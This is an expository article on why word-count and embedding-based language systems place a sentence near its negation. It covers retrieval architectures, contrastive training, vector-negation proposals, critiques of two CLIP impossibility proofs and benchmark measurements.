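# Why negation defeats similarity-based language systems, and how paired negation tests measure the failure

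## What negation changes and what similarity measures

"The drug is not safe" is the negation of "The drug is safe," so the two sentences cannot both be true. Yet they share a topic and differ by only one word, and many language systems treat them as almost the same text. Search engines are the clearest example. A search engine is meant to find documents that meet a person's need for information. No program can measure that need directly, so, as lecture slides from Stanford (2026) explain, the engine approximates it by the textual similarity between the query and each document. Someone searching for evidence that the drug is safe may therefore get a top result reporting that it is not.

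Mistakes of this kind have appeared in public search results. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023), a study of negation in search, reproduces a Google result on what to do when someone has a seizure. The result advised holding the person down and putting something in their mouth, but the University of Utah page it drew on had listed these as things not to do.

### Cue, scope and two kinds of opposition

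The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) defines negation as relating an expression to another whose meaning is in some way opposed to it. The word or affix that negates is called the negation cue. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) uses a list of 214 English cues: 167 words with a negative affix, such as "unable" and "careless", 36 single words, such as "not", "without" and "forbid", and 11 longer phrases, such as "no longer" and "rather than". Recognising cues takes some care, because the "a-" in "atypical" negates but the "a" in "attention" does not.

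Words can also express opposition without a negation cue. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) classifies two such cases as negation: verbs such as "refuse" and "lack", whose meaning includes a negative, and pairs of antonyms, in which each word is negative only in contrast with the other.

The part of a sentence that a negation cue applies to is called its scope. *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation* (Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Dr. Pridi was not forced into exile, and Field Marshal Pibul again assumed power". The "not" applies only to the part before the comma, and the sentence still implies that Pibul was a field marshal. Scope can change while the words stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts "With no job will I be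 happy", said by someone whom no job would satisfy, with "With no job I will be happy", said by someone looking forward to unemployment. Scope can also be ambiguous, as in "Everybody didn't leave", which can mean that nobody left or that a few people stayed.

Two opposed sentences may be contradictories or contraries. Exactly one of two contradictories is true, as with "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates isn't wise." Contraries cannot both be true, but both can be false. "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates is unwise" are contraries because Socrates might have middling judgement. Likewise, "The drug cures everyone" and "The drug cures no one" are both false if the drug cures half its patients. People often blur the distinction by stating the contradictory when they mean the stronger contrary. "I don't want to go" usually conveys that the speaker wants to stay away, not just that they lack a wish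 to go.

If two statements are contradictories, the right answer to one settles the right answer to the other, so a tester can fairly require a system to get both right. The share of pairs in which a system gets both right is its paired accuracy. If the statements are contraries, learning that one is false doesn't settle whether the other is true.

Two texts can also agree when only one of them contains a negation cue. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, quote two news sentences about Colin Powell, one reporting that contacts with Iran "would not stop" and the other that they "would continue". The pair has a similarity score of 4.3 out of 5 in its dataset, which is about right for a paraphrase. A system that rated any two texts with different numbers of "nots" as dissimilar would get this pair wrong.

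Negation is common in English. In a 2020 study, Hossain and colleagues ran an automatic negation cue detector over several million English sentences. They found at least one negation in 8.69% of Wikipedia sentences, 28.45% of sentences in books, 27.43% in spoken conversation and 29.92% in written conversation. The detector makes some errors, but too few to change the overall finding that roughly a quarter of English sentences outside encyclopedias contain a negation.

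Negation is scarcer in the datasets used to train and test language systems. Of the eight that Hossain and colleagues examined in 2022, seven had negation in 0.8% to 16% of their sentences. Two of the seven concern similarity. In one, the task is to decide whether two questions from Quora are paraphrases, and in the other, it is to rate how close two sentences are in meaning. In both, the researchers judged that more than 95% of the negations they inspected could be removed without changing the right answer.

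### From neighbouring words to vectors

The idea that a machine can measure similarity of meaning goes back to linguists of the 1950s, including Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth. They noticed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, which is now called the distributional hypothesis. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, illustrates it with "ongchoi", a word most English readers don't know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, that it goes well over rice and that its leaves come in salty sauces will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in similar contexts.

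One way to represent a word's use numerically is to count how often each other word appears near it in a large body of text, say within four words on either side. In counts from Wikipedia, "cherry" has "pie" nearby 442 times, "data" 8 times and "computer" twice. For "digital", the same three counts are 5, 1,683 and 1,670, and for "information" they are 5, 3,982 and 3,325. Each word's counts form a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow from the origin to a point in space. An embedding is a vector that represents a word or a text, arranged so that similar texts get similar vectors.

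The usual way to compare two such vectors, $v$ and $w$, is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}=\frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products, so it is large when both vectors have large values in the same places. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, and dividing by it keeps a frequent word from looking similar to everything just because its counts are high. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the counts above, "information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

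Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, and it has no separate value for sentences that cannot both be true. A cosine of −1 means that two vectors point in opposite directions, which does not by itself make their sentences opposite in meaning. The cosine of two count vectors cannot fall below 0, because counts are never negative. Embeddings learned by a neural network can contain negative numbers, but whether the embeddings of two opposed sentences point in opposite directions depends entirely on the network's training.

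Modern embeddings have hundreds of numbers, where count vectors have tens of thousands. Word2vec, a method from 2013, starts with random vectors and adjusts them as it processes text. When "jam" occurs near "apricot", it moves the two words' vectors closer together and moves "apricot" away from a few randomly chosen words, such as "Tolstoy". Each word ends up with one fixed vector. Later networks such as BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018, compute a new vector each time a word occurs, taking the surrounding words into account. This makes it possible to represent negation, because "safe" after "not" can get a different vector from "safe" alone. A sentence embedding condenses a whole sentence or passage into one vector, for example by averaging the vectors of its pieces.

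### Where a "not" can enter the score

Search systems differ in how much of the query and the document they process together before producing a score, so they also differ in how much a negation cue can affect that score.

The oldest systems match words. They treat a text as a bag of words, keeping the counts and discarding the order. TF-IDF, a common weighting scheme, multiplies two quantities for each word: its term frequency, which grows with the logarithm of the number of times the word occurs in the document, and its inverse document frequency, $\log_{10}(N/\mathrm{df})$, where $N$ is the number of documents and $\mathrm{df}$ the number that contain the word. Rare words thus count for much, and a word found in every document counts for nothing. The score is the cosine between the weighted query and the weighted document. In a worked example in a newer draft of *Speech and Language Processing*,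 Jurafsky and Martin (2026) score the query "sweet love" at 0.747 against "Sweet sweet nurse! Love?" and at only 0.0779 against "Sweet sorrow". BM25, a widely used relative of TF-IDF, adds up a similar product over the words $t$ of the query:

$$\sum_{t\in q}\log\!\left(\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}_t}\right)\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tf}_{t,d}}{k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{|d_{\mathrm{avg}}|}\right)+\mathrm{tf}_{t,d}}$$

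Here $\mathrm{tf}_{t,d}$ is the term frequency, $|d|$ is the document's length, $|d_{\mathrm{avg}}|$ is the average length, and $k$ and $b$ are settings that control how much repetition and length matter.

A "not" has little effect on the score under either formula. If the query lacks the word, a "not" in the document matches nothing and only makes the document slightly longer. If the query has it, it matches every "not" in the document, whatever that "not" applies to, and with a low weight because the word is so common. Older systems often deleted very frequent words before scoring, and if "not" was on the deletion list, it had no effect at all. Both formulas also ignore word order, so "safe but not cheap" and "cheap but not safe" are the same bag of words. Negative affixes cause a different problem. A plain word matcher treats "unsafe" and "safe" as unrelated strings, so a search for "unsafe"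 misses a page that says "not safe". Newer systems such as SPLADE still use one weight per word, but a neural network sets the weights.

A bi-encoder replaces word counts with learned embeddings. One network, or a pair of them, turns the query into one vector and the document into another, and the score is their cosine or dot product. This makes search fast because, as *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (2025) explains, an operator can encode the entire collection in advance and then answer each query by finding the nearest stored vectors. But the document's vector is therefore fixed before the query arrives. A "not" in the document can affect the score only by changing that one vector, which must also represent everything else the document is about. Weller and colleagues found that the bi-encoders they examined produced nearly identical vectors for two passages differing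 by a negation.

Late-interaction models, of which ColBERT is the best known, keep more detail. They store one vector for every word piece (a word or a fragment of one). For each piece of the query the model finds the most similar piece of the document, and then it adds up these best matches:

$$s(q,d)=\sum_i \max_j \; q_i\cdot d_j$$

A "not" in the document now has its own vector, but that vector counts only if it is the best match for some piece of the query. A query about whether a drug is safe has pieces for "drug" and "safe", which will usually match "drug" and "safe" in the document. Weller and colleagues checked which document pieces the first version of ColBERT selected and found no negation words among them in any example they sampled. A negation word can still have an indirect effect by changing the vectors of the words around it.

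In a cross-encoder the query and the document go through the network together, as one text with a separator between them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the score as

$$s(q,d)=W\cdot h_0(q,d)+b$$

where $h_0$ is the vector that the network computes at the first position of the joint text, and $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers that turn it into a relevance score. Inside the network every word of the query can influence how every word of the document is processed, and the reverse. A "not" before "safe" in the document can therefore meet the word "safe" in the query before there is any score. Whether it makes the right difference depends on training, but the design at least permits it. The cost is a full pass through the network for every pair of query and document, far too slow for a large collection. Cross-encoders therefore usually serve as rerankers. In a typical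 arrangement BM25 fetches 100 candidates, and the cross-encoder picks the best ten. If the page with the right polarity is not among the 100, the reranker cannot bring it back.

The newest kind of reranker is a generative language model, the sort of model behind chatbots. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested several, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The user gives the model a query and a numbered list of documents and asks it to rank them by relevance, and the model writes out the order. Because all the documents are in the same input, the model can compare a passage saying the drug is safe directly with one saying it is not, which a cross-encoder scoring one document at a time cannot do. A "not" anywhere in that input can change the probability of every number the model writes.

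### Why generative models need separate evidence

A generative language model answers a question by computing, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next, not by comparing vectors for similarity. When asked whether a drug is safe, it continues the text with an answer, and it never has to work out how similar "The drug is safe" is to "The drug is not safe". It does use embeddings. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics*, the lowest level of such a model consists of vectors much like the older distributional ones. But many more layers of computation follow, and training has shaped all of them to predict text.

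A high cosine similarity between a sentence and its negation, measured in a search model, does not predict that a chatbot will confuse the two. Chatbots do make mistakes with negation, but the evidence for this has to come from their answers and from studies of their internal workings.

Many products combine the two kinds of system, using a search model to fetch documents and a language model to write an answer from them. The second step can fail even when the first succeeds, as in an example that van den Elsen and colleagues constructed. A user asks about taking epinephrine, an emergency treatment for severe allergic reactions, without having a peanut allergy. The search model retrieves the right passage, a warning against using the drug for non-allergic conditions, but the language model writes that the drug is safe for other conditions.

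## Why word counts and single vectors place a sentence near its negation

"The drug is not safe" contains the same four words as "The drug is safe," plus "not." If a system represents each sentence by its word counts, the two representations differ only in the count for "not," and simple arithmetic shows how small that difference is.

### The arithmetic of one extra word

Suppose a sentence has $n$ different words, each occurring once. Its count vector has a 1 in $n$ places and a 0 everywhere else, so its length is $\sqrt{n}$. The negated sentence has a 1 in the same $n$ places and another for "not", so its length is $\sqrt{n+1}$. The dot product counts the places where both vectors have a 1, which is $n$. The cosine is therefore

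$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{n+1}}=\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+1}}$$

This comes to 0.894 for the four-word sentence about the drug and 0.976 for a 20-word sentence, so a single "not" makes less difference in a longer sentence.

"This medicine causes no harm" means nearly the same as "The drug is safe", but the two sentences share no words, so their cosine is 0. "The drug is cheap" is about price, but it shares three of its four words with "The drug is safe", so their cosine is 0.75. Word counts therefore rank the negation as most similar to "The drug is safe", the sentence about price second and the paraphrase last.

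Giving common words less weight, as TF-IDF does, usually brings the negation closer still. If $w_i$ is the weight of each original word and $w_{\text{not}}$ the weight of "not", the cosine becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\sum_i w_i^2+w_{\text{not}}^2}}$$

Weighting words by inverse document frequency raises the cosine between a sentence and its negation whenever the squared weight of "not" is below the average squared weight of the other words. Take "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe", and an invented collection of 1,000 documents in which "the" occurs in all of them, "is" in 900, "not" in 500, "safe" in 50 and "drug" in 10. With the weight $\log_{10}(N/\mathrm{df})$, "drug" gets 2, "safe" 1.30, "not" 0.30, "is" 0.05 and "the" 0. The cosine rises from 0.894 without weighting to 0.992 with it. Deleting "not" makes it exactly 1. The weighting is designed to play down words like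 "not", because a word found in half of all documents reveals little about a document's topic, but "not" can reverse what the document says about that topic.

Replacing counts with learned word vectors doesn't solve the problem alone. If a sentence's vector is the average of fixed word vectors, a "not" added to 20 other words contributes one twenty-first of the average. A network such as BERT can give "not" more influence by also changing the vectors for "drug" and "safe" in a sentence like "The drug is not safe", but how much they change depends on what the network learned from its training text.

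### Opposites share contexts

Training text doesn't reliably separate opposites from synonyms, because words with opposite meanings also occur in similar contexts. "Hot" and "cold" both appear near "water", "weather" and "soup". Both describe temperature and apply to the same things, and they differ only in which end of the scale they name. In *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives*, Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues (2017) report a consensus that standard measures of distributional similarity cannot tell such pairs from synonyms. They cite Saif Mohammad and colleagues (2013), who proposed that strongly contrasting words share contexts more often than other pairs do.

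A phrase and its negation also appear among the same words. "A dog was barking" and "No dog was barking" both place "dog" before "was barking". People also tend to deny things that someone might have believed. The psychologist Peter Wason argued in the 1960s that "The whale is not a fish" is easier to understand than "The whale is not a motorcycle", because only the first corrects a likely mistake. Denials therefore appear in the same discussions as the claims they deny.

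A shared sentence frame also raises similarity. Kruszewski and colleagues took 500 random pairs of nouns, whose vectors had an average cosine of 0.02. When they put the same pairs into the sentences "there is X" and "there is Y", the average cosine between the sentence vectors was 0.54. A sentence and its negation share their nouns as well as most of the frame.

### Proposals for negating a vector

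If text alone doesn't teach a system to keep opposites apart, a designer could define negation as an operation on vectors. Widdows (2003), in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval*, did this for search queries such as "web NOT internet", from someone interested in spiders. Most search systems handled such a query by retrieving documents about "web" and then discarding those that contained the string "internet". Widdows instead removed the unwanted meaning from the query vector before searching:

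$$a\ \text{NOT}\ b = a-\frac{a\cdot b}{|b|^2}\,b$$

The fraction measures how much of $a$ lies in the direction of $b$, and the subtraction removes that much. Suppose "web" is the vector (0.6, 0.8), where the first number stands for spiders and the second for computing, and "internet" is (0, 1). The dot product is 0.8, so the result is (0.6, 0), which is perpendicular to "internet". *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that in search experiments Widdows and Peters also published in 2003, this kind of projection removed both documents containing the unwanted word and documents using related terms.

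The method suits a search that excludes a topic, but it models "not" in a sentence poorly. A cosine of 0 indicates that two things are unrelated, whereas "not safe" is closely related to "safe" and incompatible with it. Kruszewski and colleagues object that perpendicularity is too strict for a phrase like "Italian but not Roman", since such a person has much in common with Romans. The method also needs a vector to subtract from. "Not internet" alone corresponds to every direction perpendicular to "internet", which is a subspace (a flat region through the origin, such as a line or a plane) rather than a vector. Lewis (2020) finds this unsatisfactory because it makes a word and its negation different kinds of object.

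One answer is to make every concept a subspace from the start. In *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2026) represent each text by a matrix $P$ that projects vectors onto its subspace, and the text's negation by $I-P$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. In their tests of whether one text implies a negated one, ordinary embeddings reached an AUC of 49% to 69%, while subspaces exceeded 90%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct case scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%. However, this algebra comes from quantum logic, which, according to *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* (2014), lacks the distributive law of ordinary logic and cannot express "if A, then B".

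Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, started from a different intuition: "not blue" should stay close to other colours. They divided a word's vector into a domain part $d$, which records what sort of thing it describes, and a value part, which they wrote twice. Negation leaves the domain alone, then flips and shrinks one copy of the value:

$$\begin{bmatrix}d\\v\\v\end{bmatrix}\longrightarrow\begin{bmatrix}d\\v\\-\mu v\end{bmatrix},\qquad 0<\mu<1$$

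The shrinking accounts for "not bad" being weaker praise than "good". Under this scheme, a high cosine between a word and its negation is correct. If $d$ is twice as long as $v$ and $\mu$ is 0.5, the cosine is 0.80, yet the sign of the last part still marks the negation unambiguously. A cosine between two texts can be high because the "not" had no effect on the encoder's output, or because it changed only a few numbers out of many.

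Hermann and colleagues then asked whether a popular kind of model could perform this operation. In that model, every word has a vector for its content and a matrix for its effect on neighbouring words. A phrase made of words $a$ and $b$ gets the vector $M_av_b+M_bv_a$ and, in their simplified version, the matrix $M_a+M_b$. For "not" to flip the value of any word it joins, its vector must be zero and its matrix must be the flipping matrix. But "not blue" should affect its neighbours just as "blue" does, so $M_{\text{not}}+M_{\text{blue}}$ must equal $M_{\text{blue}}$. The matrix for "not" would then have to be zero, which is impossible if it is also the flipping matrix.

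Their fix gives each word a number that controls how much of its matrix carries over into the phrase, and they set that number to zero for "not". "Not" then acts once, within its scope, so a car that is not blue is still a car. They reported no experiments. Kruszewski and colleagues doubted that anyone could extract separate domain and value parts from text on a large scale.

Kruszewski and colleagues argued that researchers should model negation as people use it in conversation, rather than as logic defines it. Logically, "not a dog" applies equally to wolves and screwdrivers, but someone who says "This is not a dog" suggests that the thing is something like a dog, so "it is a wolf" is a more natural continuation than "it is a screwdriver". Similarity between the nouns should therefore predict which continuations sound natural. To test this, they paired 50 nouns with possible alternatives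 and asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how plausible it would be to say "This is not an X, it is a Y" or "There is no X here, but there is a Y". After they removed pairs on which the raters disagreed, about 1,200 remained for each wording. On the test portion, the plain cosine between the two nouns correlated with the average rating at 0.86 for the first wording and 0.89 for the second. The researchers' own ratings correlated only slightly better with that average, at 0.89 and 0.93.

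Similarity is very good at identifying the alternatives that a negation brings to mind, but it cannot exclude the thing negated. "Automobile" and "car" have very similar vectors, yet "This is not an automobile, it is a car" is absurd. The data contained too few synonyms to expose this problem. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest treating negation as a function that makes some continuations more probable and others less, with very low probabilities for anything too close to the negated word. Such a function is more like what a generative language model computes than like a stored sentence vector.

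### What contrastive training rewards

Most of today's text encoders get their idea of similarity from contrastive training. The trainer supplies pairs of matching texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and processes many pairs together in a batch. For each query $q$ the training adjusts the network to raise the score of the matching document $d^+$ relative to the other documents in the batch $D$, by reducing this loss:

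$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{d\in D}e^{s(q,d)/\tau}}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity score, usually a cosine, and $\tau$ is a small number that magnifies differences between scores. The fraction is the match's share of the total, and the loss approaches 0 as that share approaches 1.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05, the right passage scores 0.80 and the 99 other passages score 0.10 each. The right passage then has a 99.99% share and the loss is 0.00008, so there is almost nothing left to learn from this batch. If the batch also contains the right passage's negation, with a score of 0.79, the right passage's share drops to 55% and the loss rises to 0.60. Training would then push the two passages apart. But if the negation isn't in the batch, its score doesn't enter the formula, so the loss is the same whether that score would be 0.79 or −0.79.

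A batch of unrelated pairs seldom contains both a passage and its negation. The encoder can tell the passages apart by topic, so training rewards it for representing topic. Training on some search data may even pull opposites together by moving them towards the same question. A passage that answers "Is the drug safe?" counts as a match whether its answer is yes or no.

Models trained on images and captions face the same difficulty. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million image–caption pairs to give matching images and captions similar vectors in a shared space. Captions usually name what is in a picture, not what is missing. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) found, when making their own training data, that purely negative captions also fit the loss badly. If a batch includes the caption "An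 image without a turtle", the loss treats every other image in the batch as a mismatch, although most of them have no turtle either. They instead used captions of the form "A but not B" and paired each image with another that showed B but not A.

Under this explanation, the failure comes from the training data, and many researchers have responded by adding negated captions or passages to training, with varying gains and side effects. Two papers from 2025 argue that no amount of data could fix the problem in CLIP.

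### A proof that no vector can mean "not a cat"

In *SpaceVLM*, Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025) observe that "not a cat" excludes one thing and allows countless others, such as dogs and apples, and offer a proof that no single vector can represent it. The proof assumes that every image and caption has a vector of length 1 and that the score of a pair is the dot product. To separate cat images from all others, the vector $n$ for the caption "not a cat" must give every non-cat image a score of at least $\beta+\delta$ and every cat image a score of at most $\beta$, for some positive margin $\delta$. The last stated assumption is that there are arbitrarily many non-cat images whose vectors are almost perpendicular to each other, with pairwise dot products no greater than some tiny $\gamma$.

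Take $m$ such images, with vectors $u_1,\dots,u_m$, and add up their scores. The total is at least $m(\beta+\delta)$. It is also the dot product of $n$ with the sum of the image vectors, and because $n$ has length 1, that cannot exceed the length of the sum. Vectors that are almost perpendicular do little to reinforce each other, so the sum grows slowly:

$$m(\beta+\delta)\le\Big|\sum_i u_i\Big|\le\sqrt{m+\gamma\,m(m-1)}$$

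As $\gamma$ shrinks to 0, this becomes $\beta+\delta\le 1/\sqrt{m}$. As $m$ grows without limit, it becomes $\beta+\delta\le 0$. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues conclude that this contradicts a positive margin.

The conclusion follows only if $\beta$ is at least 0, which they never assume. If $\beta$ is −0.25 and $\delta$ is 0.20, their sum is −0.05, and the inequality holds with a positive margin.

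The vector pointing directly away from "cat" fits these numbers. Let $c$ be the vector for "a photo of a cat", and suppose every cat image scores at least 0.25 against it while every other image scores between −0.05 and 0.05. Against $-c$, cat images score −0.25 or less and all other images −0.05 or more, so a cutoff of −0.15 separates them perfectly. The vector $-c$ has length 1, and the non-cat images can be as numerous and as close to perpendicular as the proof requires. Only the missing premise, $\beta\ge 0$, excludes $-c$.

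The sign flip also shows that the unrestricted claim, if true, would make "a photo of a cat" as impossible to represent as its negation. Reversing a vector that scores every non-cat image above every cat image gives one that scores every cat image above every non-cat image, and vice versa, so if either vector can't exist, neither can the other. The argument also has a smaller gap, because a 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular vectors, and for those the bound on $\beta+\delta$ is 0.044, not 0.

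With the missing premise added, the argument shows that no vector can be clearly similar to everything that is not a cat. Given 100 mutually perpendicular images, no vector can have a cosine above 0.1 with all of them. Whether this matters depends on the task. Someone searching a photo collection for "not a cat" needs only the order of the images, and $-c$ gives the right order. But if someone is choosing the best caption for a photo of a tree and $-c$ represents "not a cat", that true caption scores about 0, no better than the false caption "a bicycle".

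The remedy that Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues propose is itself a single vector. For a caption such as "a dog but not on grass", a language model splits off the excluded part, and CLIP encodes the wanted part as $e_a$ and the excluded part as $e_n$. The method looks for the region close to $e_a$ and far from $e_n$, and scores images by their dot product with the direction through its centre. In the paper's pseudocode, this direction is

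$$\hat d=\frac{\sin(\alpha+\theta/2)\,e_a-\sin(\alpha-\theta/2)\,e_n}{\sin\theta}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $e_a$ and $e_n$, and $\alpha$ sets how wide a region counts as close. Like Widdows's formula, it starts from the wanted vector and subtracts some of the unwanted one.

They tested the new vector on a task that asks a model to choose among four captions for a photograph. When the right caption was a negated one, the standard CLIP model chose it 6.6% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. The new vector raised accuracy to 71.8% with the same image encoder and dot product. So useful single vectors existed for these captions, but CLIP's text encoder had not produced them. The new method needed a separate language model to identify what the caption negated.

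### A proof from the spacing of concepts

Kang and colleagues make a similar claim by another route. They imagine a simplified world of $M$ mutually exclusive concepts, such as "chair" and "penguin", with no more concepts than the space has dimensions. Each concept has one representative image and one text, all vectors have length 1, and cosine is the score. In the proof, a concept's image and text share a vector. Write $x$, $y$ and $v$ for the vectors of different concepts and $\bar x$ for "not $x$". The proof requires three things:

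$$\bar x\cdot v>\bar x\cdot x,\qquad \bar x\cdot v>x\cdot v,\qquad \bar x\cdot\bar y>x\cdot y$$

"Not a chair" must fit a picture of a penguin better than it fits a picture of a chair. It must also fit the penguin picture better than "chair" does. "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" must be more alike than "chair" and "penguin", because many pictures show neither object and none in this world shows both.

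Kang and colleagues then spread the concepts as evenly as possible, so every pair has a cosine of $-1/(M-1)$ and the concepts sum to zero. They place "not $x$" at the point $\bar x$ that maximizes its total similarity to the other concepts minus its similarity to $x$. Since the other concepts sum to $-x$, this quantity equals $\bar x\cdot(-2x)$, which is greatest when $\bar x=-x$. But then $\bar x\cdot\bar y$ equals $x\cdot y$, which violates the third requirement.

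The contradiction comes from the placement rule, because the three requirements don't force "not $x$" to be at $-x$. $M$ evenly spread concepts occupy only $M-1$ dimensions, which leaves at least one direction $u$ perpendicular to them all. "Not $x$" can then be placed at $0.8u-0.6x$. With 11 concepts, any two have a cosine of −0.1. "Not a chair" scores −0.6 with the chair and 0.06 with the penguin, while "chair" scores −0.1 with the penguin, so the first two requirements hold. The third also holds, because "not a chair" and "not a penguin" have a cosine of 0.604, far above −0.1. The shared direction $u$ marks a text as negated. This arrangement meets every requirement, but the placement rule excludes it because the rule maximises a single sum.

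Kang and colleagues describe their conditions as lenient. They say that, strictly, "not X" correctly matches every image without X and should have a cosine near 1 with each of them. That stricter condition really is impossible to meet, because one vector cannot be close to many vectors that are nearly perpendicular to each other.

### Room for a sentence and its negation

Both proofs concern how well a negated caption fits an open-ended collection of images, and neither implies that a text must lie near its own negation. Kang and colleagues' placement rule gives "chair" and "not chair" a cosine of −1, as far apart as two vectors can be. The proofs therefore cannot explain why a text encoder gives "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" nearly the same vector.

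The geometry of single vectors doesn't require a sentence to be close to its negation. One number in each vector could record whether the sentence affirms (0.5) or denies (−0.5), and the rest could represent the topic, scaled so that the whole vector has length 1. A sentence and its negation would then have a cosine of 0.5. For a query seeking evidence that the drug is safe, a passage saying so would score 1, a passage denying it would score 0.5, and an affirmative passage on a completely unrelated topic would score 0.25.

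One such number isn't enough for real documents. "Safe but not cheap" needs a separate sign for each property, and a long page makes many claims that its author might have denied. Single vectors do have limits of this kind, though the best-established one isn't specific to negation. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a collection of $n$ documents in which, for every possible set of $k$, some query must score that set above all the rest by a gap of at least $2\gamma$. Queries for different sets must then lie a minimum distance apart, and a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only so many of them:

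$$d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

For a million documents and a gap of 0.2, the theorem requires at least 425 dimensions for sets of 100 documents and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. The limit is relevant to logical operators such as "or" and "not" because users can combine them to request sets of documents that have little else in common. But the theorem covers every possible set at once, while telling one sentence from its negation takes only two vectors that are far enough apart.

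## Measured similarity between sentences and their negations

A tester can measure how close an encoder places a sentence and its negation by computing the cosine between their embeddings. That number is hard to interpret alone, so many measurements add a third sentence that ought to be closer to the original than the negation is. For "The drug is safe", this might be the paraphrase "The medicine causes no harm". The encoder succeeds if the paraphrase has a higher cosine with the original than "The drug is not safe" does.

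One such test takes its paraphrases from the STS Benchmark, a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Ten encoders released between 2021 and 2024 judged the paraphrase closer to the original sentence than the negation was in 71% (all-mpnet-base-v2) to 84% (mxbai-embed-large-v1) of cases. All ten did better than guessing, which would give 50%, but even the best placed the negation closer about one time in six.

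SemAntoNeg, a harder test, combines negation cues with antonyms. For a sentence like "The door is open", the encoder has to give "The door is not closed" a higher similarity score than both "The door is not open" and "The door is closed". Guessing gives 33%. The two oldest of the ten encoders scored 31% and 35%, and the other eight scored between 47% and 69%. An encoder built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, scored 82%, but a smaller model from the same family scored only 55%.

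Older encoders did even worse. In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained six models of types that predate BERT on 1.7 million research articles. The best model's scores correlated well (0.819) with experts' similarity ratings for 100 sentence pairs. But in all six models, 13 pairs of a sentence and its negation had a higher average cosine than 11 pairs that the experts had rated highly similar. The negated pairs averaged 0.967 and the similar pairs 0.706 in a model called sent2vec, compared with 0.979 and 0.971 in one version of fastText. Blagec and colleagues ran no significance tests because the sets were small and contained different sentences.

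### The effect of shared words

A negated sentence can score as more similar to the original than a harmless rewording does. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder. The original 44-word sentence stated that additional funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while "may not be available" gave 0.98.

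Word counts alone give the same order. "Very well" adds two words to the sentence and "not" adds one, so the cosines between the count vectors are 0.982 for the rewording and 0.991 for the negation. The negation also does not contradict the original sentence, because funding that may be available may also not be available.

Kersting and colleagues also ran a larger test, in which a language model rewrote sentences from US federal regulations, changing some only slightly and making others contradict or distort the original. One detector looked for altered sentences by comparing each pair of consecutive sentences with the most similar pair in the regulations. It left half of all cases undecided and missed a quarter of the altered sentences among the rest.

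The influence of shared words is easiest to see when the same sentences are compared from different starting points. In *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested four encoders of the kind chatbots use to work out what a customer wants. A typical set of sentences was "I want to order a pizza", "I need pizza" and "I don't want to order pizza". The encoders placed the first sentence closer to the second than to the negation in only 19% to 24% of cases, but they placed the second closer to the first than to the negation in 84% to 88%.

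The negation was an edited version of the first sentence, so those two share most of their words, and neither shares as many with "I need pizza". When the second sentence only hinted at the request, as "I am really hungry" does, success rates fell to 2–4% measured from the first sentence and 67–71% measured from the second. No encoder could be expected to score 100%, because human checkers found that 9 of 59 sampled negations still conveyed the original request.

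*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), a study of cosine thresholds in AI agent systems, treats word overlap as a confounder. People usually negate a statement by inserting or swapping a word, but they restate it by replacing many words. When the researchers did not control for this difference, a restatement moved the embedding further than a reversal of meaning in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3.

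*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* then used a design that varies agreement and word overlap separately, so it includes texts that agree but share few words. With this design, the reversal moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. According to the paper, the belief that embeddings cannot represent negation may have come from the first kind of comparison.

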